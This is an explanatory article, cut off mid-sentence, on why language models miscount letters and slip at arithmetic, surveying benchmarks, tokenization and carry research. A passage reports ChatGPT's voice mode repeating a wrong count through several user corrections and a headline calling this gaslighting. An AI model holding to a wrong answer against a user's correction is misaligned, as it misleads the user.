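# Can language models be trusted with questions a simple program could answer, and what do tests of this show?

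## What are trivially computable questions, and what answers them?

A trivially computable question is a question whose answer a short, known program returns correctly every time. Examples are how many r's are in "strawberry", what 127 × 82 comes to, and whether the string 11000 contains an even number of 1s. In Python, a common programming language, each takes one line:

```python
"strawberry".count("r")          # 3
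127 * 82                         # 10414
"11000".count("1") % 2 == 0      # True
```

The top line goes through the word letter by letter and adds one to a count at every r. The bottom line counts the 1s, gets two, and checks that dividing the count by 2 leaves no remainder.

Large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, sometimes get questions like these wrong. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, answered all three incorrectly. Dataconomy (2025) reported that ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 still found two r's in "strawberry". *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that the model gave 10314 for the product and an odd count for the string. The paper also notes that GPT-5.2 can write code for complex fluid dynamics simulations, which makes these errors look strange.

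Whether a question is trivially computable depends on whether a simple program can answer it, not on how easy people find it. A seven-year-old can count the r's in a word and few adults can multiply 127 by 82 in their heads, but both questions are trivially computable. Some questions that people find easy are not. According to 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’*, when a user wanted to wash a car and the car wash was 50 metres away, ChatGPT would often recommend walking. Anyone can see that the car has to get there too, but nobody has a short program that reliably answers questions of that kind.

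Two more of Sato's tasks help show which questions are trivially computable. One is deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. A program keeps a counter, adds one for each opening parenthesis, subtracts one for each closing parenthesis, and answers yes if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered yes for a string of eleven characters, which cannot balance because its length is odd. The other task asks for the smallest number of colours that will colour a network of points so that no two connected points match. A short program can always find the right answer by trying every colouring, but the number of colourings grows exponentially with the number of points. The question is therefore trivial for the five-point network that GPT-5.2 got wrong, but may not be for a network of a thousand points.

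The question must also have a single right answer. "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" has one when it is clear that the numbers are decimals and not, say, software versions.

### Calculators and language models

*Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (Boykis, 2024) describes how a calculator works. The machine detects each key press, converts the digits to binary (a notation that uses only 0 and 1) and stores the number in a small piece of memory called a register. When the user presses an operation key, a built-in operation runs on the stored numbers. All of these operations are variations on addition. To multiply 127 by 82, for instance, a circuit can split 82 into 64 + 16 + 2, multiply 127 by each part, and add the results (8128, 2032 and 254) to get 10414. Each part is easy to multiply by because it is a power of two, so the circuit only has to shift the binary digits of 127 to the left.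 The circuit follows the same steps whether or not anyone has asked for this product before.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are chunks that it reads and writes as single units. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character. The vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm chooses by how often letter sequences occur (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that common sequences get their own tokens because this reduces the number of predictions a model has to make.

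The word "strawberry" typically becomes three tokens, and *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the split as:

st | raw | berry

The pieces contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, respectively. Other models split the word differently. The tokenizer of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, produces "str", "aw" and "berry", which are numbered 496, 675 and 15717 in its vocabulary (Legoktm, 2024, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*). The network receives those three numbers. It may well have learned from its training text how the tokens are spelled, but its input doesn't include the spelling, whereas the Python line operates on all ten letters.

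The network then turns each token number into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers that mix in information from the surrounding tokens, and ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the phrase "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software around the network picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. The model does arithmetic the same way. In Sato's example, where each digit is one token, the model continues the text "28 × 43 =" with 1, then predicts 2, 0 and 4 in turn, each time using the text with the previous digits added.

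The software can always pick the most probable token, in which case the same input should give the same output. Most products instead pick with some randomness because this produces better prose, so two users can ask the same question and get different answers.

The network does an enormous number of multiplications on ordinary computer hardware to produce a single token, but it multiplies its own internal values, not 127 by 82. If it gives the right answer, it does so because it learned something in training that works for this case, which may be a memorised product, a procedure, or some of each.

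### Three routes to an answer

Every current chat product uses the same prediction loop, but products differ in how much happens before the user gets an answer. On a trivially computable question, that difference can matter more than which model is running.

The shortest way for a model to answer is to give the answer immediately, in the first tokens of its reply. Sato made GPT-5.2 do this for the multiplication by instructing it to reply with only the integer.

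A model can also produce written reasoning, which consists of intermediate steps before the final answer, whether or not the user sees them. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so a long problem becomes a series of short ones. Barolo writes that researchers first got this behaviour by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to do it through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems.

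When language models count letters through written reasoning, they usually keep a running tally. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) prints two examples in which o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was given a string of 30 to 40 a's and b's and told not to use a tool. In one, o1 numbered the a's and ended on 27 when the right answer was 26. In the other, it numbered the b's and correctly ended on 27. A model can also tally correctly and still give the wrong answer. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a user had GPT-4o spell the word out and update a counter at each letter. The counter reached 3, but GPT-4o then called 3 incorrect and went back to 2. These are single transcripts, so they show how written reasoning can go wrong but not how often it does.

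The remaining route is a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format that names an outside program and gives its inputs. The application around the model runs that program and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. For the strawberry question, the request might contain the Python line above, and the result would be "3". Someone in the same forum thread asked ChatGPT to write and run a Python program for the misspelling "strrawberries" and got the correct answer, 4.

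When a model counts by calling a Python tool, the count is as reliable as Python. The model still has to decide to call the tool and then use the result in its answer, and Sato points out that it can make errors at both steps. For example, it may skip the call when the numbers look small. Sato therefore tested GPT-5.2 without tools, partly to find out what the model could do alone and partly because many simple applications run without them.

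An unaided answer is one the model gives without calling a tool. The model may give it immediately or after written reasoning, so anyone making a claim about unaided answers needs to specify which the tester allowed.

### The model and the system

This makes it risky to draw conclusions about a particular network from a wrong answer by ChatGPT. The model is the trained network alone, which turns text into a prediction of the next token. The system is what the user interacts with, and it consists of one or more models plus instructions, tools, and rules for choosing among them. ChatGPT is a system, which Barolo describes as an app around a GPT model, with a fixed set of instructions, safety filters and extras such as memory of past chats.

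In September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three instead of four, spelled the word out correctly, and repeated three through several rounds of correction. It had also said it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest model. The video went viral, and viewers who believed it was running on GPT-6 would have concluded that GPT-6 could not count the e's in "seventeen".

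But GPT-6 was probably not involved. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that an OpenAI employee replied to the video, explaining that voice mode runs on GPT-Live-1, an older model that can hand a question to a stronger one. It had not done so in this conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, likewise describes a voice model that can delegate deeper reasoning to other models and tools. Husk asked why a user's objection would not trigger the handover, and the employee conceded that this was a good point.

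So the video is quite good evidence about voice mode on that day, but poor evidence about GPT-6. The system had a better route available, but its rules did not select it. Landymore also concludes that few users know about such hidden arrangements or can tell when a weaker model is handling their question. That seems right, and it limits how far the routing excuses the error. Which component failed matters to a developer, but a user who asked for the number of e's still got a wrong answer.

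### How letter counting became a test

The strawberry question was going around by the middle of 2024. The OpenAI forum thread began as a bug report about ChatGPT on an iPhone, and a user called w_c_online (2024) replied on 19 June that they had reproduced the error. By 10 August, Legoktm was writing about a viral Mastodon post. In that exchange, ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still gave two for "strawberry". The general press covered the question later in August, and Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected social media posts and articles from TechCrunch and Inc.

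The press was also reporting on an OpenAI project codenamed Strawberry. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Willison (2024), said the name was a coincidence and that the company had picked a random word.

The question is appealing as a test because it fits in one line, anyone can check the answer, and the failure is funny. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that the people who typed it in already knew the answer and wanted something to talk about. Sarkar offers this as an interpretation and did not survey anyone, but probably few people needed the count. It also means that the screenshots are a biased sample, since people had little reason to post correct answers. The screenshots show that the error happened repeatedly in several products, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

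One article that Sarkar collects describes how the joke soon became a habit, with users asking each new model the strawberry question or whether 9.9 is larger than 9.11. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the decimal question to illustrate what he called "jagged intelligence", in which a model performs very impressively on some tasks but fails at some very simple ones.

On 28 April 2026, according to TechRadar (2026), the official ChatGPT account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and 9to5Google found that ChatGPT repeatedly answered one. Some people suspected that OpenAI had hardcoded the "strawberry" answer. Nobody showed that it had, and the model could also have learned the answer from two years of articles about the question. Either way, a correct answer for "strawberry" had become weak evidence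 that a model could count the letters in any other word.

Two questions remain about a system that is given a trivially computable question. The first is whether a user can rely on the answer. This depends on the system's reliability, meaning how consistently it is right across a defined class of well-posed questions, which one screenshot cannot establish or rule out. The second is whether a wrong answer is evidence about the system's other work, such as a proof, a contract or a piece of software. Reliability on trivially computable questions can differ from the quality of that other work. For example, a company could make sums dependable by sending them all to a calculator, without changing the network that drafts the contract.

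## How often do current systems get them wrong?

Published error rates on questions a simple program could answer range from under 2% to well over half. Much of the spread comes from the length of the input and from what the model is allowed to do before it answers, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the model could reason in writing or run code. The largest tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced with better ones.

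### Adding two numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how well models add. They used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." and gave each model 10,000 sums, with 100 random pairs of numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool that runs code.

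Only that last configuration had a tool, and the prompt rules out visible working. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can still reason in text that the user never sees, and Bie and colleagues do not say how much of this they permitted. They graded generously, counting a reply as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it, even if the model then gave a different final answer. None of the other prompts they tried helped significantly.

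Every model without the code tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most had a noticeable error rate by 20 digits, and the gap between the models and a pocket calculator grew especially large beyond 50. Bie and colleagues say that models sometimes get two- and three-digit sums wrong as well, but the frequent errors come with numbers so long that few people ever add them. Numbers of that length are common in computing, for example as identifiers and cryptographic keys.

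With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script and did much better. It still made some errors because it either skipped the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato identified these two weak points in tool use.

Most of the models' errors in long addition look like slips in the procedure a person uses, which is to line the two numbers up, add column by column from the right, and carry a 1 whenever a column comes to more than 9. This is surprising because a model writes its answer from the left.

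One common error is misalignment, where the answer matches the sum you would get if one number were shifted left or right. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456, or 5679006. An answer that begins 567900 therefore indicates misalignment. Bie and colleagues checked for shifts of up to ten places and required the first six digits to match, which would rarely happen by chance.

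They call the other a close carry error. It happens when a column adds up to 9, just too low to need a carry, or 10, just high enough to need one. In 11 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 10, and a model that omits the carry starts its answer with 2 instead of 3. In 10 + 19, the column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts with 3 instead of 2.

Misalignment and close carries together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Gemma 3 had the lowest share, at 55.6%. Claude's errors were mostly carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

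Misaligned answers are easier to spot when checking the result, because they tend to be wrong in nearly every digit and often have the wrong number of digits. A close carry error usually leaves very few digits wrong, so someone who only glances at the answer will not catch it.

Close carries also help explain why length hurts so much. Suppose a model slips at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

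(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five produces a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. A model that slips on 1% of close carries would get 86% of such sums right, and one that slips on 5% would get only 46% right. On a short sum with a single close carry, the second model would still be right 95% of the time. Bie and colleagues tested this formula, which assumes the same slip rate at every close carry, by counting how many each model handled before its first slip. The formula fitted Gemma 3 particularly well but fitted some others less well, because several models were less likely to slip at the last close carry.

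GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three from the left, so a number of any other length ends in a shorter token. GPT-5 could therefore be more reliable on a 60-digit sum than on a 59-digit one.

### The smallest question a model gets wrong

An average over thousands of sums is of limited use to someone who has one particular sum to do. Sato proposed a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size up to which a model makes no errors at all:

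ZEH(M) = max { n : model M answers every question in Tₙ correctly }

Here Tₙ is the set of all questions of the given kind whose size is at most n. To find the horizon, a tester asks every question of size 1, then every question of size 2, and so on, stopping at the first wrong answer. The horizon is one less than that question's size.

For immediate answers without tools, Sato found these horizons for GPT-5.2:

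| Task | What counts as size | Horizon | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | The larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 |
| Balanced parentheses | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 characters |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | A network of 5 points |

The multiplication result is better than it looks. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 126 right, then missed at least one of the 253 products in which the larger factor is 127. The parity result is indeed poor. A horizon of 4 means correct answers for only 30 strings of 0s and 1s, which are all those with four characters or fewer, and at least one failure among the 32 strings with five characters.

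A single wrong answer sets the horizon, so the measure is sensitive to chance. Sato also saw failures in the ChatGPT web product, where they appeared on some attempts and not others. Someone who types in 127 × 82 today may well get the correct answer, 10414. A horizon should exclude problems that a model gets right only some of the time, so this inconsistency doesn't refute the result, but it does mean that a single try by a reader neither confirms nor overturns it.

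Horizon and accuracy can also rank models differently. Sato tested multiplication on Qwen2.5, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) made 2,032 errors, and the version with 1.5 billion made 2,360. But the 1.5-billion version had the higher horizon, because the 3-billion version made its first error sooner. The smallest version, with half a billion parameters, had a horizon of zero because it got 1 × 1 wrong.

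For a user, the horizon is the less misleading figure if errors have serious consequences and nobody checks the answers. However, it takes many questions to measure. To establish a horizon of 1,000 for multiplication, a tester has to ask a million questions, and the result applies to only one model with one prompt.

### Counting letters

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) provides an error rate, which the strawberry screenshots could not. Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings from a large collection of text, evenly spread over lengths from 4 to 10 characters, and generated questions whose answers a simple Python function can check. A model's answer had to match the right one exactly.

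Uzan and Pinter tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, two of Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Mistral-7B. None of these is a reasoning model. They mention spelling prompts and code interpreters as ways around the problem, but did not set out to measure either.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" (4) | 77.3% | 89.5% |
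| Count different letters | "balloon" (5) | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese" (2) | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon" (7) | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Counting the letters in a word, as the famous question asks, is the easiest of the four tasks. GPT-4o was right about nine times in ten, which is better than the screenshots suggested, but an error in one word out of ten is too many for a letter counter to be useful.

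Even the 77% average probably overstates how well the models count. Most letters that occur in a short word occur only once, so a model could get many of these questions right by answering 1 without counting anything. Consistent with this, accuracy fell as the true count rose (an average correlation of −0.31), and this was a stronger relationship than the one with word length (−0.21). "Strawberry" is hard on both measures, with three r's and ten letters.

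Model size was a poor predictor of reliability here. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, counted letters correctly 71.7% of the time, about ten percentage points more than a Llama model ten times its size.

### Everyday calculations

In October 2025, *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 500 questions of the kind people ask chatbots, such as calculations of interest, doses and floor areas. The researchers used each developer's own web interface, much as an ordinary user would, so the models could write out their working. They did not control whether a product also ran code. The scores ranged from 45% to 63%.

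Their example is a deposit of $50,000 at 5% annual interest, compounded weekly for 18 months. One line of Python settles it:

```python
round(50000 * (1 + 0.05/52) ** 78, 2)   # 53892.27
```

Gemini and Grok gave the correct figure. ChatGPT's answer was $16.38 too high, Claude's was $14.23 too high, and DeepSeek's was $1.82 too low. All three were within about 0.03% of the correct amount. That is close enough for someone deciding whether to open the account, but a bank that credited the wrong amount would have to correct it.

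Herambourg and colleagues counted all three as failures, because an answer had to match the reference exactly at the number of decimals shown. If a model gave too few decimals, they asked once for more. Under this rule, rounding and precision errors made up 35% of all errors, and miscalculations made up 33%. The rest included wrong formulas, misread inputs and refusals.

So the headline figure overstates how often these products got the arithmetic wrong. If a third of each product's errors were miscalculations, between 12% and 18% of answers were wrong for that reason. Many of the questions also require more than a simple calculation, because the model must first work out which formula applies. When a short program computes compound interest, the programmer has already chosen the formula.

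Most of the team works for Omni Calculator, which offers online calculators, and every question corresponds to one of them. The company gains if readers conclude that chatbots cannot do sums. The researchers also left out the most trivial questions, which would have raised the scores. None of this makes the reference answers wrong, and anyone can check the compound interest example. But the scores of 45% to 63% come from deliberately demanding questions marked under a strict rule, so they don't measure how likely a chatbot is to get an everyday household sum right.

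### Models released in 2026

Newer models are much better at unaided multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, after seeing ten solved examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without any visible reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 96.0%. When the models had to produce filler text before answering (the numbers from 1 to 100), GPT-5.5 rose to 100%. The GPT-5.5 figures may suffer from selection effects, because OpenAI's interface does not let a tester write the opening of the model's reply. Even so, they show that a result like Sato's can quickly become outdated, though a 1.5% error rate would still be unacceptable in a calculator.

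Longer numbers still led to more errors. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook, a set of elementary tasks such as adding numbers, comparing them and picking out digits, using whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. GPT-5.4 was exactly right on 76.6% of questions with shorter numbers and 40.2% of those with longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. Ni recommends tools as a remedy for such errors, which suggests that the models were tested without them.

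Ni tested Gemini 3 at two reasoning settings. With minimal reasoning, it scored 92.5% on shorter numbers and 63.4% on longer ones. The high setting raised its score on the longer numbers to 85.0%, but used about 6,000 reasoning tokens per question and 21 times as many tokens overall as the minimal setting. On the shorter numbers, its score fell to 86.4%. Written reasoning evidently helps with long calculations, but it also gives the model more chances to spoil an answer it would otherwise have got right.

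These figures need some caution. On another test in the same study, made of school-level word problems with altered numbers, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26.4%, although Ni reports that leading models solve more than 95% of the original problems. Ni attributes the low score to the lack of extended reasoning. A fault in the prompts or the grading seems at least as likely, and such a fault could have lowered other scores too. The comparison between shorter and longer numbers is more reliable than any single percentage, since a fault would probably affect scores on both.

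Evidence on the models of autumn 2026 is thinner. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes repeated mechanics calculations by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On two of the problems, all three models were right in every set of five attempts. Two other OpenAI models did slightly worse. GPT-6.1-Sol missed once on one problem, and GPT-6-Luna missed once on each. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 30 of its attempts at the two problems, but a system with an error rate of almost 10% would still do that about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't show how reliable GPT-6 Astra is on letter counts or 50-digit sums, because mechanics problems are a poor substitute for them.

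Small models, which people can run on their own computers and companies use to save money, remain far behind. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had no tools and could produce at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right on products of two-digit numbers and 0.8% on the longest ones.

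When the slightly larger Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by an average of only 1.1%. Bolton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gets the general size of a product right but gets the exact digits wrong. Most people check a product in their heads by making a rough estimate, which will miss many of these errors.

A small model can evidently hold an exact procedure for addition, even if its ordinary training did not produce one. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on numbers of up to 30 digits, using almost the same addition prompt as Bie and colleagues. The unmodified model got 63.5% of sums right at lengths up to 12 digits and became less accurate as the numbers grew. Conventional fine-tuning on practice sums did not stop the decline. An AI agent then wrote new values directly into the network's weights, working only with sums of up to 12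 digits. In all ten official sessions, the altered model got every one of 3,000 test sums right without a calculator, including those with 30 digits.

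## Why do models that write proofs slip on counting and adding?

A model writing a proof can use each step it has written to work out the next. When it has to answer "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" with a single number, it must do all the work inside the network before it writes anything. This is hard because the model reads text as tokens, which hide the individual letters, and because the network can perform only so many steps in a row before each token. Addition is also hard because the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last column. Researchers who have looked inside these networks have found that they often add by combining many partial rules, and seldom by the procedure children learn at school.

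### Tokens hide letters

The network receives "strawberry" as a few token numbers, so it has to learn which letters those tokens contain as separate facts, much as a person learns the capital of a country. Ordinary text rarely states these facts, because any reader can see that "strawberry" has three r's.

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) measured how slowly a model learns spelling under these conditions. They trained small models from scratch on 19 tasks in an artificial language of 256 to 32,768 made-up words. Each word was a single token made of four, six or eight random letters. Seven tasks involved only whole words, such as reversing the word order of a sentence, and twelve depended on letters, such as deleting every r. None of the tasks involved counting, so the results cover only the first half of the strawberry question, which is knowing the letters.

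Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for much of the training, then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer. With 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 150 million parameters reached that point after 81,000 training steps, while one with 10 million parameters had not reached it after 750,000. When Cosma and colleagues added a small component that gave the network the letters of each token, the 10-million-parameter model reached it after 77,000 steps.

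Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join into a connected whole. Each fact of the form "this token contains this letter" is a link. A few isolated links are of little use, but once enough connect, the model can handle words whose spelling it has barely practised. The theory predicts that the delay before the rise is proportional to √(V × K), where V is the number of words and K is the number of letters in each. When the researchers rescaled the training curves by this quantity, the rises lined up.

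The models in this study were tiny, and large ones do learn many spellings, since GPT-4o gets most letter counts right. But the study gives a good reason to expect the large models' knowledge to be patchy. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly, but small changes to it still caused errors. Adding an r and a stray parenthesis was enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly. These examples were picked from a handful of attempts, so we can't estimate an error rate from them, but they resemble ChatGPT's failure on "cranberry".

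### Showing the letters does not fix the counting

Hidden letters do not seem to be the whole problem. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested GPT-4o and eight openly available models on 500 English words. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 82.4% of the time, and Llama 3 34.6%. Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in another test they interfered with the tokenizer so that each letter became its own token. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, and they concluded that tokenization does not cause the errors.

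The same study also tested whether the models could make sense of separate letters, by spelling out film reviews one character at a time and asking whether each review was positive. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text, so they could put letters together into words and meanings but could not reliably count them. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy on the counting tasks approached 100%.

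The experiment is good evidence that hidden letters are not the only obstacle. It does not show that tokenization is harmless, because all of these models had learned from ordinary tokens and had little practice at counting single-letter ones. Measuring the effect of tokenization requires changing it during training. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this in *StochasTok* by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways during pretraining, and their models learned much more about spelling. The researchers call tokenization a key factor in the strawberry error.

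Uzan and Pinter found a difference between tasks that helps reconcile these results. Models were worse at giving a letter's position when the letter was in a longer token. Their counting scores depended more on how often the letter occurred and how long the word was. Tokenization therefore seems to make spelling harder to learn, and counting without writing anything down is a separate difficulty.

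### A fixed number of steps per token

A language model has a fixed number of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 and uses them all for every token, however hard the question is. A longer input gives each layer more tokens to process, but the layer processes them in parallel, so the number of steps the model can do one after another stays the same. A Python loop has no such limit, because it runs once more for every extra character.

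Parity shows the problem clearly. To decide whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s, a program can start from "even" and switch whenever it reads a 1:

| Digit read | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|
| (start) | even |
| 1 | odd |
| 1 | even |
| 0 | even |
| 0 | even |
| 0 | even |

The correct answer is even, but GPT-5.2 answered odd. Each row depends only on the row above and one new digit, so each step is very easy. But changing any digit changes the answer, so a model that accounts for 99 of the 100 digits does no better than one that guesses.

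Several mathematical results make this precise for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that in a simplified transformer, the influence of a single character on the output shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. But changing any one character in a string of 0s and 1s changes its parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), so such a network's confidence in its answer must fall towards 50% on long strings.

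Transformers can still compute parity. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed one by hand that gets it right at any length. Training rarely finds such a solution, and Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They showed that networks whose output depends on every character have isolated weight settings, where a small change ruins the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and tends to settle on settings where small changes do less damage.

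Written reasoning gets around the limit. If the model writes the table above row by row, it runs through all its layers again for every token, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the string. For each row, it only has to look up the previous row and the next digit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one pass, provided it may write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length. Parity is one of these problems, since the machine needs to remember only "even" or "odd". The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model has them, and a real model can still make a mistake on one row and carry it to the end.

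These theorems are about long strings, but 11000 has only five characters. A large network could store the answers for all 32 strings of that length, so GPT-5.2's failure must have some other cause as well, possibly tokenization. If GPT-5.2 splits digits into groups of three from the left, as GPT-5 does, it receives "110" and "00" and has to recall how many 1s each token contains. The internet probably also has few texts that state the parity of short strings.

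Counting letters in a word is less demanding than parity, because a model that gets most of the word right still gives an answer close to the true one. Xu and Ma tested a theoretical paper's claim that a transformer's ability to count is limited by the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. If so, words with more distinct letters should cause more errors, but Xu and Ma found no such trend in GPT-4o or Llama 3. Accuracy depended instead on total length, falling once words reached about ten letters, the length of "strawberry".

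### Carries come from the right

Addition adds a difficulty of its own, which a pair of sums that differ by one unit brings out:

```
    2748          2748
  + 7251        + 7252
  ------        ------
    9999         10000
```

In the sum on the left, every column adds up to 9, so nothing carries. The sum on the right is one larger, so its last column adds up to 10. A person writes 0 and carries 1, which turns the next column from 9 into 10, and this repeats in every remaining column, so every digit of the answer changes and the answer is one digit longer.

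A person adding on paper handles this easily by starting from the right. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to choose between 9 and 1 before writing anything about the other columns. The right choice depends on the last column, through every column in between, and the model has to work all of that out in the layers that come before the first token of the answer.

Such long chains are rare, which is partly why models do as well as they do. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always produce one. The other 10 add up to exactly 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one from the column to their right. A model can therefore work out the incoming carry from the neighbouring column alone in nine columns out of ten. This shortcut works for most short sums but fails on 2748 + 7252.

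In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles carries. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the activity in its final layer as it wrote each digit. The recordings formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and each cluster split further by whether the incoming carry was 0, 1 or 2. Correct answers lay near the centres, while errors lay in the gaps between clusters and were typically off by one.

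Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ is the total of the one after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the thousands column of 2748 + 7251, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the carry is 0. For 2748 + 7252, it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000, so the carry is 1.

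On this account, the network estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If the error is typically about 0.1, a column with Φ = 0.5 would almost never go wrong, while a column with Φ = 0.999 would go wrong nearly half the time. The errors in Qwen3-4B did concentrate where Φ was near a whole number. The close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models are consistent with this account, although nobody has shown that those models represent carries this way.

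The correct digit may be partly present in the network even when the model writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums, about half of which it got wrong. The probes recovered the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues caution that the probes may be cleaning up partial, noisy information, so this doesn't show that the network holds the complete correct answer. They also used probes to flag doubtful steps in longer calculations and had the model redo them, which corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct step wrong.

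A network can learn to represent carries explicitly if the format includes a place for them. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used each space to encode the carry for the digit that followed. Large models learn from text that never requires them to develop such a method.

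### Digits on a dial and a bag of rules

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from a pattern in models' addition errors. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and when a model gets it wrong, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored each number as a single quantity, its errors should mostly be small.

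They therefore trained probes to look for separate digits, using numbers up to 2,000. The probes place each digit t at a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

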